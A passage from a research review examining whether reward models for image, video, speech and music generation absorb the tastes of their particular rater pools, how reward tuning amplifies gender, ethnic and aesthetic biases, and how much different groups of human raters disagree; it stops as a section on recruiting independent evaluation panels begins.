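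Listener-aware prediction is still in use. According to *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2026* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the winner of the emotional speech track averaged its predictions over 64 listener identities, and the accented speech winner averaged over 25. The organisers' summaries for 2025 and 2026 don't compare seen with unseen listeners, so the 2022 analysis remains the most direct published test.

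### What happened with text

Text researchers have tested models on new annotators with more kinds of data. The largest drops in performance appear in Geva and colleagues' 2019 study of three datasets. They trained a language model without five annotators' examples, tested it on those examples, and compared its accuracy with that on a random split of the same size. They repeated this with five different groups of annotators.

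In OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, accuracy fell by 12 to 23 points for every group. In the other two datasets, accuracy rose for some groups and fell for others. The largest drops were about 10 points in CommonsenseQA and 5 in MNLI.

The new annotators might have written harder questions. To check, the researchers took one prolific annotator at a time and moved 10–30% of that person's examples into the training set. In OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on the person's remaining examples quickly rose by 10–20 points, so the model had been missing something specific to the annotator. In MNLI, accuracy barely changed.

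However, these annotators wrote the questions, and their phrasing can reveal who wrote an example. Raters who choose between two finished images add nothing to the images that could identify them, so the drops would probably be smaller with a reward model.

Judging tasks are a closer match. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, trained models on people's judgements of texts, with the number of annotators ranging from 82 to 1,481 across the five larger datasets. In one version the model saw only the text. In another it also received an embedding of the annotator, much as UTMOS does with listeners. The researchers tested both versions on familiar and new annotators:

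| Judgement | Text only, familiar annotators | Text only, new annotators | With annotator embedding, familiar | With annotator embedding, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 75.1% | 74.9% | 75.7% | 73.9% |
| Emotion | 63.0% | 62.9% | 70.0% | 62.0% |
| Which of two texts is funnier | 54.3% | 54.3% | 58.2% | 53.5% |
| How committed a speaker is to a claim | 40.8% | 40.8% | 44.2% | 40.3% |
| Sentiment | 47.1% | 43.9% | 60.2% | 40.8% |

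The annotators had individual tastes, since giving a model the annotator's identity raised its accuracy by 13 points for sentiment and 4 points for humour. But the text-only model didn't have that information, and its accuracy barely fell on new annotators except in the sentiment task. An ordinary reward model resembles the text-only model because it isn't given the rater's identity either. The humour task is especially relevant because it asks people to choose between two items, as preference datasets do.

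The closest parallel to reward tuning is Ouyang and colleagues' 2022 work on InstructGPT, a language model tuned on the preferences of about 40 contracted labellers. They divided the labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested each model on the fifth. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by labellers in the training groups and 69.6% of choices by those left out.

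The held-out labellers in the human evaluation hadn't taken the screening test that the training labellers had passed, but they agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the training labellers. Skipping the test evidently didn't make the group less consistent, so careless answers are unlikely to explain its similar preference for the tuned model.

A loss of 2.8 points suggests that the reward model had learned a little about its particular labellers. But all these people came through the same vendors, so the experiment couldn't detect a taste that the vendors' workers shared.

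### Image reward models on one another's test sets

For images, researchers have mostly tested reward models on one another's datasets, which does bring in different rater pools. The Pick-a-Pic paper by Kirstain and colleagues and the HPS v2 paper by Wu and colleagues, both from 2023, together give these accuracies:

| Reward model | Source of its training choices | Pick-a-Pic test | ImageReward test | HPD v2 test |
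|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | Pick-a-Pic's volunteers | 70.5% | 62.9% | 79.8% |
| ImageReward | an annotation company's staff | 61.1% | 65.1% | 74.0% |
| HPS v2 | 57 contractors | not tested | 65.7% | 83.3% |
| First HPS | Discord users | 66.7% | 61.2% | 77.6% |

PickScore and HPS v2 each lead on the test from their own dataset. PickScore beats ImageReward by 9.4 points on Pick-a-Pic's test but loses to it by 2.2 points on ImageReward's test, a swing of 11.6 points. Each model has some advantage on its own dataset, since neither a better model overall nor a harder test would easily explain this reversal.

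The raters are only one possible source of that advantage, because the datasets also differ in their prompts and images. Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite user prompts as single clear sentences, removing many style words, for both training and testing, so HPS v2 was tested on the kind of prompt it was trained on. Xu and colleagues took ImageReward's prompts and images from DiffusionDB, a public collection of users' prompts and the images generated from them.

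The images also affect how much raters agree. HPD v2's test includes weak generators, such as GLIDE, that nearly everyone ranks low. Its annotators agreed on 93.1% of pairs comparing GLIDE with Stable Diffusion 2.0, but on only 65.2% of pairs comparing Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 2.0. Including weak generators helps explain why every model in the table scores highest on HPD v2. Pick-a-Pic's test also allows ties, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with the others.

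HPS v2's result on ImageReward's test is more surprising. It scored 65.7%, slightly above the 65.1% for ImageReward itself, which was trained on ratings by annotators from the same company that labeled the test. The difference is too small to establish which model is better, because with 6,399 comparisons each score has a standard error of at least 0.6 points, as large as the gap. Still, training on ratings from that company didn't give ImageReward a clear lead.

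It might still have helped, because HPS v2 had other advantages. It learned from nearly five times as many choices as ImageReward and started from a larger pretrained model. Xu and colleagues' experiments with ImageReward indicate how much such differences can matter. Increasing the training set from about 1,000 prompts to 8,000 raised accuracy from 63.1% to 65.1%. With the larger set, replacing the pretrained base model, BLIP, with CLIP lowered accuracy to 63.0%. Each change moved accuracy by about two points, over three times the gap between HPS v2 and ImageReward.

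The first HPS offers the best hint that a reward model can learn the tastes of a particular group of raters. It was trained on about 25,000 choices by Discord users, fewer than a fifth as many as ImageReward, yet it beat ImageReward by 5.6 points on Pick-a-Pic, whose volunteers also came partly from Discord. On ImageReward's own test, it scored 3.9 points lower than ImageReward. Online hobbyists may share tastes that hired annotators lack, but they also write similar prompts and use similar generators, which could produce the same pattern.

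To separate these explanations, researchers would need to have two pools of raters judge the same images for the same prompts, then train one reward model on each pool's choices. No known study has done this with the image reward models in the table.

### Image reward models on new users

*Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026) does hold out individual users. About 200 people rated images from two recent generators, Flux 2 and Nano Banana, and the researchers kept 27 of these people entirely out of training. Several reward models then predicted which of two images each of the 27 had rated higher. HPSv3 was right 64.3% of the time and ImageReward 59.8%, while the researchers' own model, which adapts to each user, reached 66.3%.

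Existing reward models can therefore predict the preferences of raters they weren't trained on better than chance, even for images much newer than ImageReward's training data. But because no one in this study supplied training ratings for HPSv3 or ImageReward, there is no accuracy figure for the original raters to compare with. The study therefore can't show how much accuracy those models lose when the raters change.

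The researchers did make that comparison for their own model, using image pairs on which users disagreed. A model that gives everyone the same prediction can do no better than chance on such pairs overall. The adaptive model got 61.4% right for familiar users and 55.2% for new users, when given a small sample of each new user's ratings. It had learned individual tastes, and it lost about half of its advantage over chance with new users. As with Deng and colleagues' annotator embeddings, though, this model is given information about whose choice it is predicting, which an ordinary reward model lacks.

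Other work on personalised image models also uses the records of who made each choice. Bai and colleagues took the 631 most active Pick-a-Pic users and held out 50 of each person's choices, so the test uses new choices by people already seen in training. *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) regrouped Pick-a-Pic and two other datasets by user to test predictions for individuals.

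No known study has used these records to retrain PickScore with some users left out. Its accuracy on those users would probably drop only slightly, since the text-only models lost little accuracy on new annotators.

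## Does tuning amplify what the reward model learned?

A preference too weak to affect a reward model's accuracy can still change a generator. Tuning favours the preferred trait in every output, so a small difference in scores may cause a large shift in the images. To test this, researchers optimise for a reward score and measure a trait the prompt doesn't specify, such as a doctor's gender. They also need a baseline, because generators and the general image-and-text models used to build reward models have biases of their own.

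### Raising the score of a single image

In *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues ran ReNO, which adjusts only the starting noise, for 100 steps on three fast generators: SDXL-Turbo, SD-Turbo and a version of PixArt-α.

In the first experiment, the prompts named a person's gender and often an ethnicity and an everyday activity, such as eating a pizza. A program checked the images for sexual content. Raising PickScore increased the share of flagged images by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Bare skin as a share of the visible person also rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. No other reward, including CLIP, the model PickScore was built from, had larger effects.

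That comparison suggests that Pick-a-Pic added something, but it doesn't show whether this came from the users' choices or from the images they were shown. Abdel Magid and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that found child sexual abuse material in the dataset, so the app's bans hadn't kept such content out. They also gave each reward its own weight, so some of the differences between rewards may reflect how strongly each one influenced the tuning.

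The second experiment used prompts that named only an occupation and a setting. For each prompt, the researchers searched for starting noise that produced a person of a chosen gender and ethnicity, then optimised for a higher reward. A program classified the people before and after optimisation by comparing them with photographs of volunteers who had reported their own ethnicity. Of the subjects not initially classified as White, 89.2% were classified as White after optimisation with HPS, 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP. The vast majority of subjects initially classified as White remained so.

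CLIP's 36.2% is a rough measure of what happens without preference data. HPS also started from CLIP, so its preference training probably explains much of the 53-point gap. ImageReward started from BLIP, which the researchers didn't test.

The special starting noise could have exaggerated the shift, because it forced each generator away from the person it would usually produce, and any disturbance might have let the image drift back. But more non-White subjects kept their apparent ethnicity when the researchers lowered the reward instead of raising it, so the direction of the change mattered. HPS and ImageReward also ranked White subjects highest in sets of existing images that differed mainly in race and gender, even when the prompt described the person as "dishonest".

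All these measurements were automated, so we don't know whether people preferred the results. Anyone shown the images from before and after tuning would see that a Black doctor had become White. But an ordinary panel compares images of a doctor from two different systems, and both fit the prompt. Raters who are asked which picture is better have no reason to mention the change, whether or not they come from the training pool.

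### From preference data to tuned video

*From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) traces gender and ethnic bias from people's choices to reward models and then to video generators.

They began with pairs of images, one showing a man and the other a woman. HPD v2's annotators leaned towards men for 18 of 26 activities, and Pick-a-Pic's users leaned towards women for 11 of 18. These counts are weak evidence, because if a coin toss had decided each activity, splits at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time for HPD v2 and 48% for Pick-a-Pic.

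Next, the researchers generated pictures of men and women from seven ethnic groups doing 42 activities, and had reward models score them against prompts that didn't mention gender. They then tuned one video generator, derived from VideoCrafter2, on each preference model. The table gives the average score for men minus that for women, in standard deviations, and the share of the tuned generator's videos that showed men, converted from the published bias scores:

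| Reward model | Men's score minus women's | Men in the videos |
|---|---|---|
| None (untuned generator) | – | 90% |
| CLIP | −0.07 | not tested |
| HPS v2 | +0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |
| Built to prefer men | +1.53 | 98% |
| Built to prefer women | −0.74 | 65% |

HPS v2, HPSv2.1 and PickScore were all trained from CLIP, so the differences between their scores and CLIP's show what preference training added. Preference training moved HPS v2 by 0.68 towards men but PickScore by only 0.04 towards women. Most of PickScore's slight gender lean was already in CLIP, unlike the preference for attractive faces that Mannering and colleagues measured.

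Even HPS v2's shift may not reflect its annotators' views of men and women. If the better-made images in HPD v2 happened to show more men, annotators who ignored gender would still have taught the model to prefer men.

The last two rows of the table come from an experiment that removes this confusion. Cai and colleagues trained two reward models on the same 2.94 million man-woman pairs, labelling the man as the winner for one model and the woman for the other. They also added other pairs from HPD v2. Changing only the labels reversed the preference. But no real pool of raters would choose by gender every time, so the experiment shows that the mechanism works, but not how strong it usually is.

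Every tuned generator moved in the direction of its reward model's lean, but a larger lean did not always produce a larger move. Tuning on HPSv2.1, with a lean of 0.10, reduced the share of men more than tuning on the model built to score women higher, with a lean of 0.74. PickScore scored men and women almost as CLIP did, yet tuning on it reduced the share of men by 21 points. Tuning may have amplified a tiny lean, or these reward models may have given higher scores to some other feature that was more common in videos of women. Since nobody tuned the generator on CLIP itself, it is unclear how much of PickScore's effect came from Pick-a-Pic.

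The same uncertainty applies to T2V-Turbo, which was tuned with HPSv2.1 and two other reward models. Despite HPSv2.1's lean, T2V-Turbo showed men in 92% of videos, up from 88% for VideoCrafter2, its untuned base. The other two reward models may have outweighed that lean.

Cai and colleagues found slightly more women than men doing these activities in WebVid-10M, a large set of training videos. They therefore suspect that the untuned video generators' bias towards men came from the image generators on which they were built. Tuning on PickScore or HPSv2.1 made the output more balanced because the reward model's bias was in the opposite direction to the generator's.

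The ethnic mix changed much less. For prompts that said only "a person", the published scores imply that 89% of the people shown were White before tuning and 87–93% after, if the baseline is an even split among the groups that appeared. Because so few were non-White before tuning, there was little room for the convergence that Abdel Magid and colleagues observed.

Three vision-language models judged gender and ethnicity in the videos, and three researchers checked 400 of them. The study did not ask anyone which videos were better. A rater who saw 20 videos from each generator would see about 18 men from the untuned one and 19 from the one tuned on HPS v2, a difference a panel is unlikely to notice. The same tuning also raised the share of videos in which the person's apparent gender never changed between frames, from 89% to 98%. A panel could fairly reward that improvement without detecting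 the shift towards men.

### Bright pictures and dim ones

Raters can see brightness and detail in each picture, so a panel that likes them can reward them directly. In *Follow-Your-Preference*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) studied such tastes in inpainting, where a generator fills in a missing part of an image. For each prompt, they produced 16 versions, had a reward model pick the best and worst, and tuned the generator to favour the best. They did this with nine reward models on two generators, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill.

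HPS v2 led to bright, detailed images with vivid colours, and PickScore to dimmer, simpler and more muted ones. An extended study, *Follow-Your-Preference++* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), had the general-purpose model GPT-4 rate these traits. The ratings for BrushNet were:

| Reward used for tuning | Brightness | Composition | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS v2 | 79.2 | 83.0 | 81.3 |
| Average ranking of all nine | 78.2 | 80.9 | 78.5 |
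| PickScore | 73.5 | 75.0 | 70.6 |

For FLUX.1 Fill, the largest gap between HPS v2 and PickScore was only 1.2 points. How the images looked after tuning also depended on the generator. Tuning with HPS v2 made BrushNet's already vibrant images garish, but it made FLUX.1 Fill's plainer images look better.

To explain the difference, Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4 rate 1,000 pairs from each preference dataset. In HPD v2, the winning images scored 1.4 points higher than the losing ones for brightness, 3.6 for composition and 4.1 for colour. In Pick-a-Pic, no gap exceeded 0.25 points. Pick-a-Pic's users were therefore roughly indifferent to these traits, and PickScore's results may look dim mainly because HPS v2's are so bright.

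The gap in HPD v2 also has two possible sources. Its annotators may have liked vivid, detailed images, or they may have chosen the better-made image in a dataset that mixes strong and weak generators. HPS v2 learned to reward vividness in either case.

A same-pool panel seems more likely to miss this bias than any other in these studies. If HPD v2's contractors do like vivid pictures, they might like BrushNet's garish output, while Pick-a-Pic's users might not. Nobody has asked either group. The 30 volunteers in the blind comparisons only compared generators tuned on the average ranking with untuned or rival systems.

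Averaging the rankings reduced the extremes because the reward models' differing biases partly cancel, but any bias they all share remains. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the simple average still allowed overoptimisation, and tried other ways of combining the scores. One of these amplified the shared biases, which they offset by giving more weight to CLIP and another model that hadn't been trained on human preferences.

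### Faults that no rater shares

Tuning also amplifies the reward model's own errors. Hong and colleagues tested reward models on 202 pairs of images, in each of which people had judged one image distorted and the other free of distortions. HPS scored the clean image higher in only 53% of pairs, barely better than chance, and ImageReward did so in 66%, with a few ties. Raters from the pool that labelled the training data could see these distortions too. Tuning on HPS together with an object detector only partly helped, and the colours remained over-saturated.

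TIA2, a benchmark that Kim, Jeong and colleagues built in 2024, provides earlier evidence of the gap between reward models and people. It has 550 prompts with 50 images each, and three people judged whether each image matched its prompt. Given one matching and one non-matching image, PickScore would rank the matching one higher about 73–79% of the time, depending on the type of prompt, compared with 66–77% for ImageReward and 60–72% for CLIP. ImageReward did worst on prompts that asked for a specific number of objects.

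The researchers thank their labellers by name, which suggests the labellers were people they knew, not the crowd whose choices trained either reward model. But the disagreement may also come from TIA2's instruction to prioritize how well the output matches the prompt, since the reward models were trained on choices that also depended on appearance. The benchmark can't separate the models' errors from the effect of this difference in instructions.

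In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about 5 million votes from Arena, a website where visitors compare images without knowing which generators made them. Their judges came from the same pool. When they tuned the generator FLUX.2-dev on that reward alone, the score kept rising while quality soon levelled off and then fell. The same happened with PickScore. The faults they describe include unrequested, garbled text and photographic realism in pictures meant to be cartoons. MusicRL had a similar problem in sound.

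Ban and colleagues responded by adding checklists for the content of each prompt and detectors for known faults. If a detector found a fault, it cancelled any positive preference reward for that image. Avoiding the fault earned no extra reward, so the generator couldn't raise its score just by passing the detector's check.

The resulting version of FLUX.2-dev gained 69 Elo points on Arena's leaderboard, equivalent to winning about 60% of comparisons with the original. Arena's visitors cast both the training votes and the votes that determined the ranking. They could penalise garbled text, but catering to any taste peculiar to them would have raised both the reward and the ranking. Finding out how much of the 69-point gain depends on such tastes would require a panel from outside Arena.

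### A second reward model as judge

A held-out evaluator, a reward model used only for testing, can expose errors specific to the reward model used for tuning. It is less useful for finding biases that both models learned from similar raters.

Shen and colleagues saw this happen. As they tuned on more data selected by HPS v2, the scores from ImageReward, PickScore and an aesthetic predictor went up along with HPS v2's own, while GPT-4's ratings went down. Their initial comparison on BrushNet shows how much the choice of judge can matter:

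| BrushNet tuned on | HPSv3's score | GPT-4's rating |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 5.75 | 79.4 |
| HPS v2 | 5.98 | 79.9 |
| PickScore | 5.75 | 82.7 |

HPSv3 ranks the HPS v2 version first, while GPT-4 ranks the PickScore version first. HPSv3 has a different design from HPS v2 but was trained partly on HPD v2, the dataset used to train HPS v2. Shared raters may therefore explain part of HPSv3's ranking, though the two models could also have similar faults for other reasons.

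GPT-4 is also only a proxy for human raters. On 500 inpainting pairs, it agreed with volunteers 86% of the time, compared with 82% for HPS v2, 80% for PickScore and 77% for ImageReward. Its lead is modest, and agreement on a broad sample of images doesn't guarantee agreement on images tuned to exploit a particular reward.

The small model from earlier shows why a second reward model can be a worse judge than people. Suppose its errors have a correlation of c with those of the first. The gain it reports is

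m(Var q + Var s + ρ Var t + c Var e)/SD(r)

A human panel doesn't share the program's error, so the last term disappears. In the earlier shared-bias example, common quality rose by 1.41 and an unrelated human panel saw a gain of 2.12. If c is 0.5, the gain measured with a second reward model trained on an unrelated pool would be 2.40. Two models that both started from CLIP could easily have correlated errors.

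Agreement among reward models is especially doubtful evidence of improvement when a prompt asks for something unconventional. *Position* (2025), a paper on aesthetic tuning, found that reward models penalised images that faithfully followed requests for unusual aesthetics and scored historically important artworks far below AI-generated pictures. If a generator made a pretty image when asked for an ugly one, several such models might all score it as an improvement.

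A held-out reward model is a better check when the training reward didn't come from human preferences. In *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026), the training reward was a program that reads the text in an image and checks it against the prompt. The judges included HPSv3, a held-out reward model, which had no raters in common with the training reward because that reward used no human ratings. The human comparison was less independent, since one of the paper's authors made all the judgements.

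## How far do groups of raters disagree about images and sound?

If a reward model has learned its training pool's taste and tuning has exaggerated it, a second panel will notice only if its own taste is different. In the small model, whether the panel notices depends on ρ, the correlation between the two pools' tastes. No known study has measured ρ for the pools behind the main preference datasets. The available studies compare raters by age, gender, ethnicity, country or expertise, and often measure something other than which image raters prefer.

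### Harm

One of the most detailed comparisons for generated images concerns harm. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 30 groups of raters through Prolific, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. After excluding careless raters, they had 31,980 responses from 637 people to 1,000 images and their prompts, a dataset called DIVE. The raters scored, from 0 to 4, how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it.

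Personal harm scores averaged 1.08 for women and 0.85 for men, and 1.20 for Black raters and 0.77 for White raters. These gaps are small compared with the differences between individuals. If ties count as half, a woman gave a higher score than a man 55% of the time, and a Black rater gave a higher score than a White rater 57% of the time. A rater aged 18 to 27 gave a higher score than one over 43 only 50.3% of the time. When raters were asked how harmful others would find the image, the figures for gender and race fell to 52% and 53%.

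Raters also agreed only slightly more with their own group than with other raters. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.27 within the ten broad groups, such as all women or all White raters, and from 0.23 to 0.25 between each group and everyone else.

In the small model, agreement within a group reflects common quality, shared bias and the group's own taste. Agreement with outsiders includes only the part of that taste that outsiders share. The ratio of within-group agreement to agreement with outsiders therefore estimates how much more the group would gain than outsiders if a developer tuned a generator on the group's ratings.

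The ratio was 1.12 for Black raters overall and 1.38 for Black raters aged 18 to 27, the highest of any group. If outsiders saw a gain of one standard deviation, they would prefer the tuned generator about 76% of the time, while panels from these two groups would prefer it about 79% and 84% of the time, respectively. The ratios probably overstate the effect a little, because a group that scores every image higher agrees less with outsiders even if it ranks the images the same way.

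Some demographic groups had no common view. East Asian raters over 43 agreed with outsiders more than with one another, with a ratio of in-group to out-group agreement of 0.83. The East Asian category combined Prolific's "East Asian" and "Middle Eastern" raters, which may partly explain this.

Rastogi and colleagues also simulated how often a small panel's verdict would change with its members. They repeatedly drew five scores from one group and five from everyone else, and classed an image as unsafe for either set if that set's average exceeded a threshold. Of the 450 images in the "bias" category, Black, Latinx and South Asian raters each tended to flag 24 to 28 (5–6%) that everyone else judged safe.

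DIVE probably shows more disagreement than an ordinary set of images would, because the researchers favoured images on which earlier raters had split. But all the raters used the same platform, lived in the United States or the United Kingdom and spoke fluent English, so pools recruited in different countries could disagree more.

### Cultural fit

When an image shows a particular culture, raters may disagree more because of differences in knowledge than in taste. *CULTURALFRAMES* (Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) collected 10,911 ratings of 3,637 images showing greetings, festivals, family life and similar scenes in ten countries. Three people from the country shown rated how well each image matched the prompt, including details that the prompt implied but didn't state.

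One prompt described families sharing dumplings at Chinese New Year, and raters objected that the image showed baozi, a kind of filled bun. Someone unfamiliar with either food might have given the image full marks. The researchers didn't test this, because they showed each image to raters from only one country. Differences between countries' scores could therefore come from the raters, the prompts or the generators' weaknesses.

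The rankings were still fairly stable. GPT-Image matched prompts best across the ten countries, followed by Imagen 3. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Flux were much closer to each other, averaging 0.66 and 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1. Stable Diffusion usually scored higher, but Flux did better in Germany, Poland and Iran. We'd expect this if changing the rater pool mainly affected the order of models with similar scores, though the prompts also differed by country.

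Men and women differed little overall, averaging 0.74 and 0.72 for prompt match. Women scored images higher than men did in Chile (0.80 against 0.68) but lower in China (0.60 against 0.70). Raters aged 45 and over averaged 0.68, compared with 0.75 for those aged 18 to 24. Random splits of the ratings produced gaps of only about 0.01, so age probably had some effect. The largest age gap, 0.77 against 0.45 in Chile, is less trustworthy because the country had only 35 raters, with an average age of 31, so very few can have been 45 or over.

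Some disagreement comes from raters using the scale differently. Two Polish raters complained that an image didn't show real pierogi, but one gave it 0 for prompt match and the other gave it 0.5. Asking them to choose between two images would remove that difference.

A panel may also need to know how a community wants to be seen. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes work with three disability organisations: one representing people with vision impairments in Kenya, and two representing people with dwarfism, in Kenya and the United States. A lead from each organisation rated generated images from 1 to 5. The researchers then trained a separate scoring model, a "community scorer", on each lead's ratings and tested it on new images.

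They measured rank correlation with the lead's ratings, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation:

| Organisation | HPS v2 | Community scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Vision impairment, Kenya | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Dwarfism, Kenya | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| Dwarfism, United States | 0.17 | 0.50 |

HPS v2, which was trained on the preferences of 57 contractors, thus predicted poorly what the leads wanted. But those contractors had answered a different question about different images. If asked how well these images represented blind people in Kenya, they might have given answers closer to the lead's than HPS v2's scores were.

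With one rater per organisation, the lead's taste is also hard to separate from the community's view. The researchers chose this design because the leads had first consulted their members. The Kenyan lead for vision impairment, for example, had held a workshop with 16 people and consulted more than 50 on field trips. When that lead rated some images again six months later, the new ratings agreed only moderately with the earlier ones (0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers think the lead had become better at spotting errors, such as a cane in the wrong setting.

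### Sharpness and artefacts

The ratings in *CULTURALFRAMES* give only limited support to the idea that groups agree more about technical faults than about culture. Within countries, raters agreed slightly less about image quality (0.28) than about prompt match (0.32). Raters preferred Imagen 3 for quality, but those in Asian countries tended to give lower scores on several criteria, including quality.

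Raters' answers to the quality question depended only partly on technical flaws. When they gave a low score, they cited artefacts, such as blur or distortion, 70.4% of the time and said the image looked unnatural 50.9% of the time. Nayak and colleagues found that "unnatural" often meant that a scene seemed implausible for the culture shown. Raters from elsewhere might notice the same artefacts but not realize that the scene was implausible.

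The disability organisations' leads had a similar difficulty in early trials. They couldn't consistently judge how an image represented people when its quality was poor, so the researchers asked for one overall rating. Asking for different ratings of accuracy and looks therefore helps only if raters can judge each one separately.

Agreement also depends on how much the images differ. HPD v2's contractors agreed far more often when one of two generators was plainly weak than when both were similar. These contractors were a single pool, but a fault obvious enough for 50 of them to agree on would probably be obvious to other raters too. It is less clear whether different pools would agree about subtler faults, such as slight softness or an odd shadow, and none of these studies compared pools' judgements of such faults in the same images.

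Agreement between rater pools also does not prove that a judgement is valid, since the preference for attractive faces appeared in both human raters and reward models trained on different pools.

### Individual taste

Individuals differ much more than demographic groups do in these studies. Maerten and colleagues had 15 people rate the beauty of each of about 5,000 images. When their model predicted the choices of people it had not seen before, leaving out demographic details reduced its accuracy only from 70.6% to 70.3%, averaged over this dataset and two older ones. Removing the part that represented individual users raised accuracy to 71.9%, so what the model had learned about those users evidently did little to help it predict new people's choices.

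Many of the disagreements were over pairs of images that a person liked almost equally. When the researchers excluded pairs with similar scores, the model's accuracy on new users rose to nearly 80%. A new panel is therefore most likely to reverse weak preferences.

The same project included an experiment in which people judged images optimised for their own taste. A language model wrote 20 variations of a prompt, an image generator rendered them, and a reward model chose the best as the starting point for the next round, for up to five rounds. The reward was either the taste predicted for one of six users, or a general model such as HPSv3. Users then chose between pairs of images without knowing how they had been made:

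| Images | Preference score (Elo scale) |
|---|---|
| Optimised for the judge's own taste | 1065 |
| Optimised for another user's taste | 1038 |
| Not optimised | 1016 |
| Optimised for HPSv3 | 959 |

The first two rows come close to measuring rater overlap at the level of a single person. Being the person the image was optimised for added 27 points, equivalent to a win rate of about 54%. That is a small advantage, but the model had captured only part of each person's taste. The experiment also changed the prompts rather than the generator, so reward tuning could produce a larger or smaller effect. All six users came from the pool that had trained the model, so the comparison can't measure the effect of sharing a pool.

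The last row might show how a new pool of raters responds to a learned bias. These users had no known connection with HPSv3's annotators, and by the standard Elo formula they would prefer the original images to the HPSv3 ones about 58% of the time. Maerten and colleagues describe the images optimised for general reward models as oversaturated, and attribute this to the tastes of dominant groups among those models' annotators. Their evidence is that their own model produced more saturated images when they optimised for younger users. Most of HPSv3's new annotators were under 40, which fits that explanation.

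But HPSv3's annotators never judged these images, and they might have disliked them too. In that case the reward model would be at fault, and a panel from the training pool would have caught the problem. The link with age is also indirect, because it comes from images made with the model's predictions rather than from a comparison of younger and older people's choices.

### Judging someone else's taste

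Judges can be asked to go by someone else's taste. *PrefGen* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that infers a person's taste from images they liked and disliked, then generates new images to match. Fifteen people with experience in visual design saw a user's history and two images made for the same prompt by different methods, and chose the image that better fitted the prompt and the user's taste. They chose PrefGen's image over each rival method's more than 63% of the time.

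The liked images gave every judge the same standard, so a designer who hates neon colours could still see that they suited a user who loves them. A different panel would therefore probably reach a similar verdict, though the researchers didn't test one. This suggests that developers could reduce the influence of judges' own tastes by showing them examples of what the intended user likes.

### Speech

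Speech researchers have long used several kinds of listener in one test. In the Blizzard Challenge, teams build speech synthesisers from the same recordings, and listeners compare the results. According to *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026), the organisers first tried paid listeners from Mechanical Turk in 2010.

By 2021, the Blizzard Challenge had three groups of listeners: paid native speakers of Spanish, volunteers who considered themselves speech experts, and other volunteers (*VRAIN-UPV MLLP's system for the Blizzard Challenge 2021*, 2021). All three groups rated how natural the speech sounded on a scale of 1 to 5. Microsoft's entry, described in *DelightfulTTS* (2021), scored significantly higher than every other system and wasn't significantly different from a real recording.

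These naturalness results combine the three groups, so they can't show whether experts and paid listeners agreed. A system could lead the combined ranking even if one group placed it second. Averages for each group would be a useful test of the third premise, because the groups heard the same systems and answered the same questions.

Evidence from listeners with different native languages suggests that rankings of speech systems can stay similar even when the pool of raters changes greatly. *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?* (2021) had 304 native speakers of Japanese rate samples from 187 systems, many built for English. The researchers recruited in Japan for practical reasons, and cite earlier work that found very strong correlations between Japanese and native English listeners' ratings.

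Such correlations are easier to get when systems range from robotic to nearly human. They don't guarantee that listeners will agree about two good systems that differ in, say, how warmly they read a sentence. Listeners can also rank systems alike but use the scale differently. A gap like the one Ren and colleagues found between men's and women's scores could distort a comparison of two systems' MOS if a mostly male panel rated one system and a mostly female panel rated the other. The gap matters less when the same panel rates both.

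The question listeners are asked can affect the results more than who the listeners are. In the 2011 Blizzard Challenge, the systems that sounded more natural all joined together pieces of recorded speech, while the less natural ones generated speech from a statistical model. The pattern was roughly the reverse for intelligibility. A developer who replaced the listeners but kept asking only about naturalness would have missed the difference in intelligibility.

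### Music

The evidence on how much trained and ordinary listeners agree about music is indirect. Reward models trained on experts' ratings predicted the votes of Music Arena's visitors well, which suggests that the two groups have fairly similar tastes, at least when the tracks come from different systems.

Cultural knowledge may affect ratings of music as it does ratings of images. Someone who grew up with a musical tradition may notice a wrong rhythm or instrument that other listeners accept. This is an inference from the image studies, and the effect would be larger for prompts that request a particular style than for those that request background music.

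### When a new pool is likely to change the verdict

The middle column below combines the findings with inference, since most of these studies weren't designed to test evaluation panels.

| Judgement | Would a different pool change the verdict? | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in borderline images | For a minority of images | Moderate: many groups judged the same images, but all came from one platform |
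| Fit to a particular culture | Probably, if the new raters don't know the culture | Weak: no image went to raters from two countries |
| Portrayal of a community | Probably, if the new raters are outsiders | Weak: one lead per organisation, compared with automatic scores |
| Obvious blur or distortion | Unlikely | Weak to moderate: raters agree about large faults, but mostly within one pool |
| Slight faults in good images | Unclear | Weak: low agreement even within countries |
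| General appeal of images | Possibly, when the systems are close | Moderate for differences between individuals, weak for differences between pools |
| Fit to another person's known taste | Probably not | Weak: inferred from the design of a study with one expert panel |
| Naturalness of speech | Unlikely when systems differ widely | Moderate: strong correlations between Japanese and English listeners |
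| Appeal of music | Possibly, when the systems are close | Weak: inferred from reward models' predictions |

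## How to recruit an independent panel

Most of the decisions that make a panel independent are made before anyone sees an output. The procedure below starts with the target population and ends with a report on the panel. No known study has tested it on reward-tuned generators, so it relies on research into online surveys and on inference from the small model.

### Name the target population

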